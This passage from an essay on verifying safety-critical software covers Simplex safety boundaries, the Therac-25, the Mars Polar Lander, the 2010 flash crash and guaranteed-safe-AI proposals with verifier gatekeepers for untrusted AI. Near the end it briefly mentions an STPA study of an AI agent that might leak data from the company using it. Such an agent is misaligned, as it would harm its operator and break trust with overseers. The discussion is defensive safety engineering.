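corrections, which is about 1.05 at the low end and 2 at the high end. Even the worse figure only doubles the work, so repair still makes progress, as Halpern assumed. The risk lies in the new errors that engineers don't find before the next flight.

### Which tasks people give to software

Halpern's comparison suggests a further argument that he did not make. John Garman, then deputy chief of NASA's spacecraft software division, wrote in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (1981) that software is the easiest place to correct problems. He said the Shuttle's software had repeatedly saved money and time during the vehicle's development. NASA counts over 2,000 changes to the software's requirements before the first flight. Garman added that project teams almost never know at the beginning what they want from their software.

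If software is the easiest part of a system to change later, people have a reason to leave to it whatever they can't yet decide. The functions with the vaguest goals would then tend to end up in software, giving it a worse record than hardware even if it were just as reliable at any given function. This inference combines points from Halpern and Garman, neither of whom draws it.

A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that easy functions fail in 1 case in 1,000 and hard ones in 1 in 10, whichever medium they are in. Suppose also that 90 per cent of hardware's functions are easy, and 90 per cent of software's are hard. The overall failure rates are

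hardware: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.1 per cent

software: 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 9.0 per cent

Software looks eight times worse, and the medium has made no difference at all.

The same reasoning weakens McCarthy's comparison, which favours software. Hardware dominated the Shuttle's risks partly because its engines had to contain burning fuel at enormous pressure, and no program had a comparable task. Failure shares do not separate the effect of the medium from the effect of the task, whichever side they favour.

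Software's defenders can use this argument to excuse any failure by saying that the task must have been hard, and Littlewood found no good way to measure how hard a problem is. A fair test would follow functions whose requirements stayed the same while engineers moved them from hardware to software. Even if software did well in that test, passengers would still need to know whether the system they are sitting in will work. If the tasks that people understand least tend to go to software, that is a reason for caution about software-intensive systems, whatever the cause.

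### Consistent behaviour and the right behaviour

Halpern defined dependability as "consistency in reacting to given inputs", and excluded the "ability to guess what I want". By this definition, the braking logic of the Warsaw A320 was dependable, because it would have kept the reversers locked on every landing with one strut uncompressed. In the notation D, S ⊢ R, Halpern claimed that money and care can make a program meet the specification S, but he did not address whether S is right.

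In May 1992, astronauts on the Space Shuttle Endeavour were trying to reach a stranded Intelsat satellite when the routine that calculated their engine firings failed to settle on an answer. It held the Shuttle's position and velocity to a higher numerical precision than the limits it checked them against. Controllers nearly abandoned the rescue before they worked around the problem by sending up a suitable value from the ground. The National Research Council traced the problem to erroneous requirements. It had found that the contractors' inspections mostly compared one description of the software with a more detailed one and generally did not check whether the requirements were correct, so more inspections of that kind would not have caught the error.

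Missile defence makes the omission more serious. Halpern called its calculations well understood, because computers already predict the paths of satellites and spacecraft from sensor readings. That is true of calculating an object's path once someone has decided to shoot it down, but making that decision is harder. Adams asks what the system should do if it cannot tell a Soviet missile from another country's, or if a Soviet missile is heading for East Germany. Halpern dealt with decoys mainly by arguing that a country with few missiles might not have decoys, and that some weapons could destroy everything in a large area. He also accepted a defence good enough to deter a rational enemy. These may be sensible choices, but they make the problem easier by changing R, not by improving the programming.

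### New tasks

The Shuttle's software task was less stable than its reputation suggests. Fourteen upgrades changed about 152,000 lines of code in total between 1983 and 1991, according to the National Research Council. But most upgrades changed only a few per cent of the program, the vehicle stayed much the same, and the team could learn from each flight. When United Space Alliance, the contractor that later ran the Shuttle, had to add a large new function, it wrote new guidance for testing it because its checks had become specialised for relatively small changes (United Space Alliance, 2001).

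The 1993 committee also found that engineers passed on important parts of the method by word of mouth and on-the-job training. *Space Shuttle Program Primary Avionics Software System (PASS) Success Legacy* (Orr and Peltier, 2010) lists low morale and an unstable workforce among the project's problems, especially from 1993 to 1998. A new project can buy the tools and copy the four steps, but it can't hire a team that has already spent ten years on the same program. NASA's next big project, the Space Station, needed far more software than the Shuttle, and the committee found that NASA had no plans for a single contractor to integrate it or for independent checks.

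### When identical inputs do not recur

Halpern promised identical outputs only under identical conditions, and in a system that does several things at once those conditions include timing. Suppose that two processes take ten steps each, and that the computer can switch between them after any step. The steps can then occur in

20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756

different orders. With twenty steps each, there are about 138 billion. An error may appear in only a few of these orders, and a tester who enters the same data twice will not necessarily get the same one.

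On 10 April 1981, a software timing fault delayed the Shuttle's first launch. About twenty minutes before the planned lift-off, the backup computer could not synchronise with the other four. Garman explains that the first computer to start up calculated when its regular tasks should begin. It normally used its own clock for this because the queue of waiting tasks was empty. Two years earlier, a change had put an entry in that queue without anyone noticing, so the computer used the entry's time instead. A year after that change, a programmer slightly lengthened a delay to fix an unrelated overload, which moved the entry further into the future. From then on, there was a 1-in-67 chance that the calculated starting time would seem to have passed already. Nearly all the tasks would then run one cycle late, and the backup would ignore data that arrived outside the expected times.

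Engineers restarted the computers, and the Shuttle flew two days later. One of the laboratories had apparently run into the fault about four months earlier, but a tester who tried again would probably have seen nothing wrong. Halpern's principle still holds, since the same timing would have produced the same fault. But nobody could recreate the timing without first knowing that it mattered. Recreating it is even harder in a network, because the timing also depends on traffic and on computers that belong to other people.

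## The view that only the limits on behaviour need to be verified

Even the Shuttle team, with its large budget and years of practice, flew software with errors it had not found. Some engineers conclude that people should stop trying to verify the whole of a complex program. They would add a simple, separate mechanism, called a safety boundary, to keep the program from doing the worst things, and verify only that mechanism. If the boundary holds whatever the program does, nobody has to specify everything the program should do or know how it works.

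The computer scientist Lui Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this "using simplicity to control complexity". His first example is a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow method, bubble sort, is correct, but would like to use a much faster program that they can't verify. They can run the fast program first and check that its output is in order. If the output fails the check or arrives late, they use bubble sort instead. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, whereas bubble sort may need about 500 billion. At 100 million comparisons a second, the check takes a hundredth of a second and bubble sort may take about 83 minutes. Users always get a correct list, but they may have to wait for it when the fast program fails.

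A check on order alone would pass a faulty program that returned the list 1, 2, 3 every time. Sha therefore lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, change or delete them. Even for sorting, stating the limit correctly takes some thought.

### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A sorted list can be checked before any error in it does harm, but a steering command takes effect at once, and engineers may have no way to tell whether it is the right one. In Sha's Simplex architecture, they check whether a simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety after the command, which is easier than checking whether the command is right.

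The architecture has a complex controller that normally runs the system, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, explains how the switch works. At regular intervals, it reads the state of the system (for a car, position and speed) and the complex controller's current command. It then calculates every state the system could reach before the next check. The complex controller stays in control if all of these states are safe and the simple controller could keep the system safe from any state it could be in at that check. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

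Yang and colleagues call a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over there and keep the system safe indefinitely. A state can be safe now without being recoverable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a wall has not yet crashed, but no controller can stop it in time.

The proof that the arrangement works is short. The system starts in a recoverable state. The switch leaves the complex controller in control only if it has established that the state at the next check will also be recoverable. Otherwise, the simple controller can take over safely, because the current state is still recoverable. The proof assumes that the switch can read each command and that the command stays the same until the next check, but it assumes nothing about how the complex controller chooses its commands. That makes the method attractive for systems that keep learning in use, which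 Mehmood (2021) considers a poor fit for classical verification.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software that Boeing developed for the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary controller can handle.

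### When a car has to start braking

A car driving straight towards an obstacle shows where the limit has to be. At speed v, with a constant braking deceleration a, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. It also covers a distance vt during the reaction time t, which here includes the wait for the next check and any delay in the brakes. The complex controller may therefore keep control only while the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

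d > vt + v²/2a

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before braking begins and 40 metres while braking, so the simple controller must take over while the obstacle is still at least 50 metres away. At twice the speed, that distance is 180 metres.

This formula assumes that the car holds its speed during that half-second, but a faulty controller might accelerate. If A is the greatest acceleration the engine can produce, the condition becomes

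d > vt + ½At² + (v + At)²/2a

If A is 2 metres per second squared, the limit rises from 50 metres to 54.35 metres. If the engineers kept the 50-metre limit, the car could begin braking at 21 metres per second with 39.75 metres left, and would hit the obstacle at about 24 km/h.

Engineers can prove that the simple controller will stop the car by finding a barrier certificate. This is a formula that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or less at the start, and never increases while the simple controller is in charge. For the car, one such formula is

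B = v²/2a − d

or the braking distance minus the distance left. While the car brakes, v falls at the rate a, so the first term falls at the rate v. The distance d also falls at the rate v, so B stays constant. If B is zero or less when braking begins, it is still zero or less when the car stops, and d cannot have become negative.

Yang and colleagues had a computer find barrier certificates for a water tank and for a car that must stop at a sign. The search took about 1.5 seconds for the car, and a separate program checked the result in 0.3 seconds. Both systems are very small, with one and two continuous variables. The switch also has to calculate which states the system can reach, and the work tends to grow exponentially with the number of variables. Engineers can reduce the computation by overestimating those states. This is safe, but the simple controller then takes over when it doesn't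 need to.

The 50-metre limit assumes a dry road. If the road is wet and the real deceleration is 2.5 instead of 5, a car that starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second will hit it at about 51 km/h. The engineers could plan for ice, with a deceleration of 1, but then the simple controller would have to take control 210 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road. Yang and colleagues also assume reliable hardware, because Simplex is not meant to handle broken parts. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex*, point out that existing methods for designing the backup controller set no deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

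The method also needs a safe fallback, which for a car is usually stopping. The lock on the Warsaw A320's thrust reversers was also a limit on behaviour, but neither locking nor unlocking the reversers was safe in every situation.

### The Therac-25

Sha requires engineers to show that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited sold, relied on its main software for limits that earlier machines had enforced separately. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and some of them died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

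The Therac-25 could treat patients with an electron beam directly, or it could fire a beam about a hundred times stronger at a target to produce X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The strong beam could kill a patient if the X-ray equipment was not in its path. An older model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks that physically prevented it from operating in an unsafe arrangement, and independent circuits that monitored the beam. The manufacturer left more of this protection to software on the Therac-25.

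In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction completed in that time. The screen showed the corrected treatment while part of the machine still had its X-ray settings. The patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second instead of the intended 180, and died five months later.

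A different fault caused the last accident, in Yakima, Washington. The software checked the turntable's position only if a certain number was not zero. A routine added one to that number each time it ran, but the number could take only 256 values, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press a button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

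The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler fault. On that machine it blew fuses but didn't injure patients, because the separate circuits shut the machine down. This is close to the comparison missing from Halpern's argument, since two similar machines had the same programming mistake and only one had independent hardware limits. A single case doesn't show how often such limits work, but it does show that they can contain a mistake nobody knows about. The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis had left out programming errors. After the accidents, the company added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25 that could shut off the beam after a single pulse.

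### Guaranteed safe AI

A radiation machine has a few quantities to limit, and engineers know what they are. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending the approach to AI systems in general, including systems whose inner workings nobody understands. They want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee of safety, which would rest on three components:

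- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. It must cover every effect that matters for safety, and it must include its own uncertainty.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable and how much risk people will tolerate.
- The verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the AI or a particular output meets the safety specification if the world model is right. This may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

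In terms of D, S ⊢ R, the world model supplies D, and the safety specification covers the part of R that concerns safety.

Each component can be weak or strong. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, or a set of causal models that experts have fully audited. A specification might be a sentence in English that another AI interprets, or a handwritten formal rule for one limited property. Ordinary testing counts as a weak verifier. For a strong guarantee, Dalrymple and colleagues require at least a method that measures how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not covered.

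They suggest giving a self-driving car detailed rules for the situations its makers have modelled and a smaller set of core safety rules for everything else. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over and keep to the core rules. This resembles Simplex, except that doubt about the model can also trigger the handover.

A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even if finding it takes enormous effort. As with sorting, people would need to trust only the checker, so an untrusted AI could search for the proof.

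The guarantee still depends on how often the world model is wrong. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably stays safe for n steps in the model will, by Dalrymple and colleagues' estimate, stay safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps and the system takes ten steps a second. Over 10,000 steps, or just under 17 minutes, the proof guarantees only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding harm. If the model is wrong once in a million steps, the guaranteed chance over the same period is 99 per cent. The real system may do much better, since not every mistake in the model leads to harm, but the proof does not guarantee that.

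### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, objects to this plan in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He wants formal verification to be among the methods people use, but he thinks its advocates claim too much for it. He says that with the three components, "you've just moved [the problem] around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent that time working out directly which threats they face.

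He also argues that even a small AI model contains billions of numbers, far too many for verification tools to analyse. That is a strong objection to proving things about the AI itself. It matters less if the verifier checks each output, because then no one needs to understand how the AI works, as with the fast sorting program.

The objection about the world model is harder to answer. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. They also argue that an AI can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. I think this second reply is weaker, because a verifier's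 model has to cover every route that would work for an attacker, who needs to understand only one.

Much of the disagreement is about what people want to prove. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, both co-authors of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, for machines that make DNA. He understands it as a demand for proof that a sequence is safe for humans, and says this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues describe two goals. One is a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens, which seems feasible if the specification is a list of forbidden sequences. The other is an AI that can verify whether the risk from any sequence is below some limit, which requires predicting what new sequences will do in a human body. They acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule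 is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply.

Omohundro answers the general difficulty by arguing that engineers can design new systems to make proofs possible, so they don't have to prove things about existing ones. He and Tegmark propose starting with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, then combining them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. They would also replace neural networks with ordinary verifiable programs where possible. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such programs can compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best.

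Engineers already work this way when they choose a structure whose strength they can calculate. This reply is convincing for the parts of a system that engineers control, such as a lock or a processor. But they can't redesign the people who use the lock or the body that a drug enters, so they can only restrict what the machine may do to those people or that body.

### What happened to the Safeguarded AI programme

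Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice through a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in mid-2024 and should finish at the end of 2027. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade people to release powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verified what the AI did.

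The plan has since changed a great deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to fund specialised machine-learning research because general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the needed skills anyway. Nora Ammann has replaced him as programme director, and he is now an adviser. Her revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that the £18 million set aside for that research went to tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before.

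ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for AI that controls physical systems, and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. ARIA says it made the shift because AI is progressing quickly and defending against attacks is urgent. The shift also avoids some of the hardest modelling, since a firewall handles messages in a defined format, while a power grid depends on weather and people.

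The results so far are mostly groundwork. One team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and begun working with companies to test applications. In May 2026 Ammann still listed deployed systems with quantitative guarantees among the programme's hoped-for results. ARIA opened another call for proposals in September, with decisions due at the end of November 2026.

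Ammann partly accepts the critics' point. She writes that as proof becomes easier, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need to examine those most carefully. She adds that a buyer also needs a good reason to believe that a proof describes the system they received. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, these checks will still take the most work.

### Harms that fit a boundary and harms that don't

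Collisions are the easiest case. Sensors can measure distance and speed, engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, and the car can usually stop safely. A limit on a drug dose is similar. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify how the patient will behave, but if each press releases 1 milligram and the button then does nothing for six minutes, the patient can get only about 10 milligrams an hour, however often they press. A doctor still has to judge whether that amount is safe for the patient.

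Access also suits a boundary, because a computer can refuse every login without the right credentials, although people may still share their passwords.

Other harms are hard to define at all. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no finite specification can completely capture an idea like "harm". If H(O) is the uncertainty about what counts as harmful, and I(O; I) is how much of it the specification I removes, then Young's claim is

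I(O; I) < H(O)

This amounts to the claim that someone who knows the specification will still be unsure about some cases. The claim is plausible but close to what Young assumes at the start. Young recommends physical limits on a machine's speed, force and reach, which, like a circuit breaker, work whatever the software does.

Limits on behaviour can work without a complete definition of harm, because they can forbid some harmless behaviour too. A slow, weak robot can't strike anyone hard, and its owners lose only some useful movements. Deception is harder to limit this way because it uses the same words and channels as honest help. The only simple limit that would prevent all deception is to stop the system communicating, which would make it useless as an adviser. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on facts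 about the listener's life, so the world model would need enormous detail. A rule against advice that the AI believes to be harmful avoids this problem, but verifying it requires a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

Unfair treatment also often can't be detected from a single decision. One refused loan doesn't show whether the bank would have approved a similar applicant from another group. Regulators could require equal approval rates for the two groups, which a computer can check. But a bank could meet that rule by lending to people in one group who can't repay, and the monitor would find no violation.

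## The view that safety depends on the whole system, people included

A safety boundary works best when one machine can do the harm and a sensor can measure how close the harm is. Nancy Leveson, who reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, thinks many accidents instead arise from interactions between parts that all work as their makers intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example in the *STPA Handbook* from Washington state, where ferries carry cars between islands. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, so the cars were disabled when the ferry moved them. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

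### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that something does its specified job for a given time. Engineers can estimate it for each part and combine the results. If a device needs all of its 100 parts, and each independently has a 99.99 per cent chance of lasting a flight, the device's chance is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent.

Leveson argues that safety can't be calculated this way. Let A be an accident and F the event that at least one part fails. Then

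P(A) = P(A | F) P(F) + P(A | not F) P(not F)

where the vertical bar means "given". Better parts reduce P(F) and so the first term. The second term covers accidents in which every part meets its specification, and better parts do nothing to reduce it. In these terms, Leveson and Thomas claim that engineers could ignore the second term in most older electromechanical equipment, but that software now lets people connect so many parts that they no longer can. They support this with examples and do not measure either term.

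Leveson's early work was closer to the idea of a boundary. In *Building safe software*, Leveson (1986) proposed starting from the few unacceptable outcomes and working backwards to rule them out. She noted that it is often easier to specify what a system must not do than everything it should do. But she already warned that analysing the software alone would have limited use, because most accidents start where parts of a system meet.

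People are among those parts. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in a crosswind in Moscow, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not close, so the thrust reversers stayed locked, as they had at Warsaw. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, the engines pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment.

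### STAMP and STPA

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a problem of control. A controller may be a program, a person or an organisation. It gives commands, receives feedback, and chooses its next command using a process model, which is its current picture of what it controls. The Moscow pilots' process model included working reversers. Accidents happen when controllers fail to keep the system within its safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. STAMP applies at every level, so an airline controls its pilots through procedures and training, and a regulator controls the airline.

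STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this model to look for accidents before they happen. It has four steps:

1. The analysts list the losses that the people concerned want to prevent, such as deaths or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst surroundings. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
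3. They take each command and ask when it would create a hazard. A controller might omit it, give it in the wrong situation, give it too early or too late, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. They write causal scenarios that explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe command might have no effect. The causes can include false feedback, a missing requirement or a broken part.

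In the notation D, S ⊢ R, much of the fourth step is a search for false domain assumptions, including assumptions about people.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA never heard from its Mars Polar Lander after it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, gives the most probable cause as software that shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators could not rule out six other plausible causes.

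In the STPA analysis, the loss to prevent is loss of the mission, and the hazard is that the lander hits the ground faster than it can withstand. The controller is the flight software, which commands the engines and receives feedback from a radar and from a magnetic sensor in each of three legs. The command to shut down the engines is unsafe if it comes too early, because the lander falls, or more than 50 milliseconds after touchdown, because the engines may tip the lander over. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the early command to the software's process model, which had the spacecraft already on the ground because vibration from the unfolding legs had produced a false touchdown signal.

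The legs unfolded at about 1,500 metres, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. A false signal shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two readings, and one of 20 milliseconds or more always would. For a length T in between, if the signal starts at a random moment between readings, the chance is

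(T − 10)/10

When engineers later ran two tests on the legs of a similar lander at Martian temperatures, they recorded six signals lasting between 7.3 and 26.5 milliseconds. Each test produced at least one signal longer than 20 milliseconds, which was long enough to shut down the engines.

At 40 metres, the program checked whether any sensor was stuck on. The false signals had ended by then, so the sensors passed. But the program had not erased the touchdown it had recorded earlier, and it would have stopped the engines at once. The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second, and Martian gravity is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so it would have hit the ground at

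√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 21.6 metres per second

or about 78 km/h. The planned speed was 2.4 metres per second.

The sensors behaved as tests had shown they would, and the engines would have obeyed their command. The system requirements said not to use the sensor data until the lander was near the ground, but the people who wrote the software specification left that out. The software started reading the sensors early to even out the processor's work. JPL found that the system requirements called for this because sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on other missions; Leveson and Thomas wrongly say the software engineers decided it. The precaution therefore helped expose the lander to a new danger.

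The investigators also described how people missed the fault. A leg test on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code without the specialist responsible for the sensors. A year later, they unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors sent no signals because the wiring drawings were wrong. Technicians corrected the wiring and checked the sensors by pushing on the feet, but they did not unfold the legs again. Much of the development staff was working 60 hours a week, and many key technical areas each depended on one person. The project had also saved money by not transmitting data during the descent. JPL called this defensible for the project but indefensible for the wider Mars programme, because engineers on later missions would learn nothing from a crash. STAMP makes the same distinction between levels of control.

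In another respect the case supports STPA less well, because an older method identified the danger before the landing. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL experts analysed the coming landing with a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works back to its possible causes. They listed a premature touchdown signal among the dangers. Lockheed Martin, which had built the lander, then described the software's design and testing to them, and they came away with no concerns. Their final report was dated two days before the landing. STPA might have produced the same warning earlier, leaving more time to act on it, but someone would still have had to check the code.

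### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. For evidence, they refer readers to presentations at MIT's own workshops on the method.

Published comparisons are less favourable. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques for Safety-Critical Software* (2015), Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner had 21 students apply STPA, fault trees and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. In FMEA, analysts work out how each part can fail and what would follow. The students found more software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time for it. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (2019),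 Sulaman, Beer and colleagues analysed a car's collision-avoidance system with both methods. STPA revealed more software hazards and slightly more hazards from interactions, while FMEA revealed more component failures.

These studies are small, but they support using STPA alongside older methods more than replacing those methods with it. Counting hazards also doesn't show whether the extra ones would have hurt anyone. The results probably depend heavily on the analyst, a criticism Leveson made of fault trees in 1986 that applies to STPA too. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the fourth step, partly to help new users who get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps.

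In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent that might try to leak data from the company using it. He concluded that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. This was an exercise on paper, so it doesn't show whether a company that used STPA would have fewer incidents.

### Systems that have no single specification

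STPA assumes that analysts can decide what belongs to the system. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers have some control over. But a ferry company following that advice would probably have left out the rental cars' anti-theft devices, which belonged to someone else.

For the largest systems, some engineers think this problem has no complete solution. *Ultra-Large-Scale Systems* (2006), a Software Engineering Institute study for the US Army, compared such systems to cities. People with different aims keep building and rebuilding parts of a city without a specification for the whole, and the authorities influence the result through zoning, building codes and shared services. *Large-scale complex IT systems* (Sommerville et al., 2012) described "coalitions" of systems whose owners may cooperate or compete, with nobody in charge of the whole. Each owner has their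 own R, and there may be no S that satisfies all of them. Each owner's D also includes assumptions about the other owners, who can change what they do without telling anyone.

Sommerville and colleagues used the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 as their example. US share indices, already down more than 4 per cent that afternoon, fell another 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

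At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm, which Mother Jones (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth over $4 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

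A simplified calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Let B be the other trading per minute, m the number of times traders resell each of the program's contracts, and V the total volume. If the market settles down,

V = B + 0.09(1 + m)V

and so

V = B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

If B is 10,000 contracts and there are no resales, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute. If each contract is resold nine times, it sells 9,000 a minute. With eleven resales, the volume keeps growing until something else stops it.

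In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said that there was "no one culprit". In 2015, however, US prosecutors accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he later pleaded guilty to this practice. The market as a whole had no specification, but the selling program could have had a better one that included a price limit, which might have prevented much of the damage.

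### Constraints, monitoring and authority

If nobody can verify such a system in advance, people have to keep it safe while it runs. They set constraints on its parts, monitor whether those constraints and the assumptions behind them still hold, and use what they learn to revise the rules. Someone also needs the authority to stop or change the system.

The 2010 crash tested part of this. At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. This simple safety boundary worked without anyone having to specify the right price, but it did not cover individual shares, which people traded elsewhere. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 share trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, and in June they began to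 pause trading in any large company's share that moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

This kind of learning was possible in the market because it survived and the exchanges could undo many of the worst trades. It wasn't possible with Mars Polar Lander, since nobody on Earth could intervene in the last seconds of its descent. Parnas's missile shield would have had the same problem. For systems like these, engineers need most of their evidence beforehand, even if the specification is doubtful. Where there is time to intervene, the approach relies on supervisors to notice the problem and act, which they don't always do.

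### When a system is safe enough

STPA produces a list of scenarios and constraints but doesn't estimate the probability of an accident. Two designs may both satisfy every constraint on their lists while one is ten times as dangerous as the other, and a regulator couldn't tell which from the STPA results.

Leveson and Thomas reply that software and people don't fail at random in the way a probability calculation requires, so the numbers from older methods can be badly misleading. They cite the Boeing 787's battery, whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. At the manufacturer's rate, the chance of two or more such events in 100,000 hours is about 1 in 20,000.

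That is a good reason to distrust the manufacturer's estimate, but regulators still have to decide whether an aircraft may fly. They can use STPA to identify which assumptions to question and which dangers still have no remedy, but it can't measure how much danger remains after the engineers have dealt with everything it identified.

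## How reliable verified hardware is

Hardware can fail far more often than its manufacturer predicts, as the Boeing 787's battery did. Most arguments about software still treat hardware as the standard to reach. Digital chips are the fairest test of that standard because a chip's design is logic, like a program's, and chipmakers spend about half of each project checking it.

### How engineers verify a chip

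Engineers write a chip's design in a language that describes how stored values change at each tick of the chip's clock. Software translates this description into logic gates and then into a layout for the factory. Simulation is still the main way to check such a design, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026). Engineers often write a reference model, a simpler program that computes what the specification requires. They give the design and the model the same inputs, many chosen at random within the rules for using the chip, and investigate any difference in the results.

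Coverage measures show which lines of code, states and combinations of events the tests have reached. But a test can reach a line without checking that the result is right. Zheng and colleagues also warn that no single measure can show that verification is complete.

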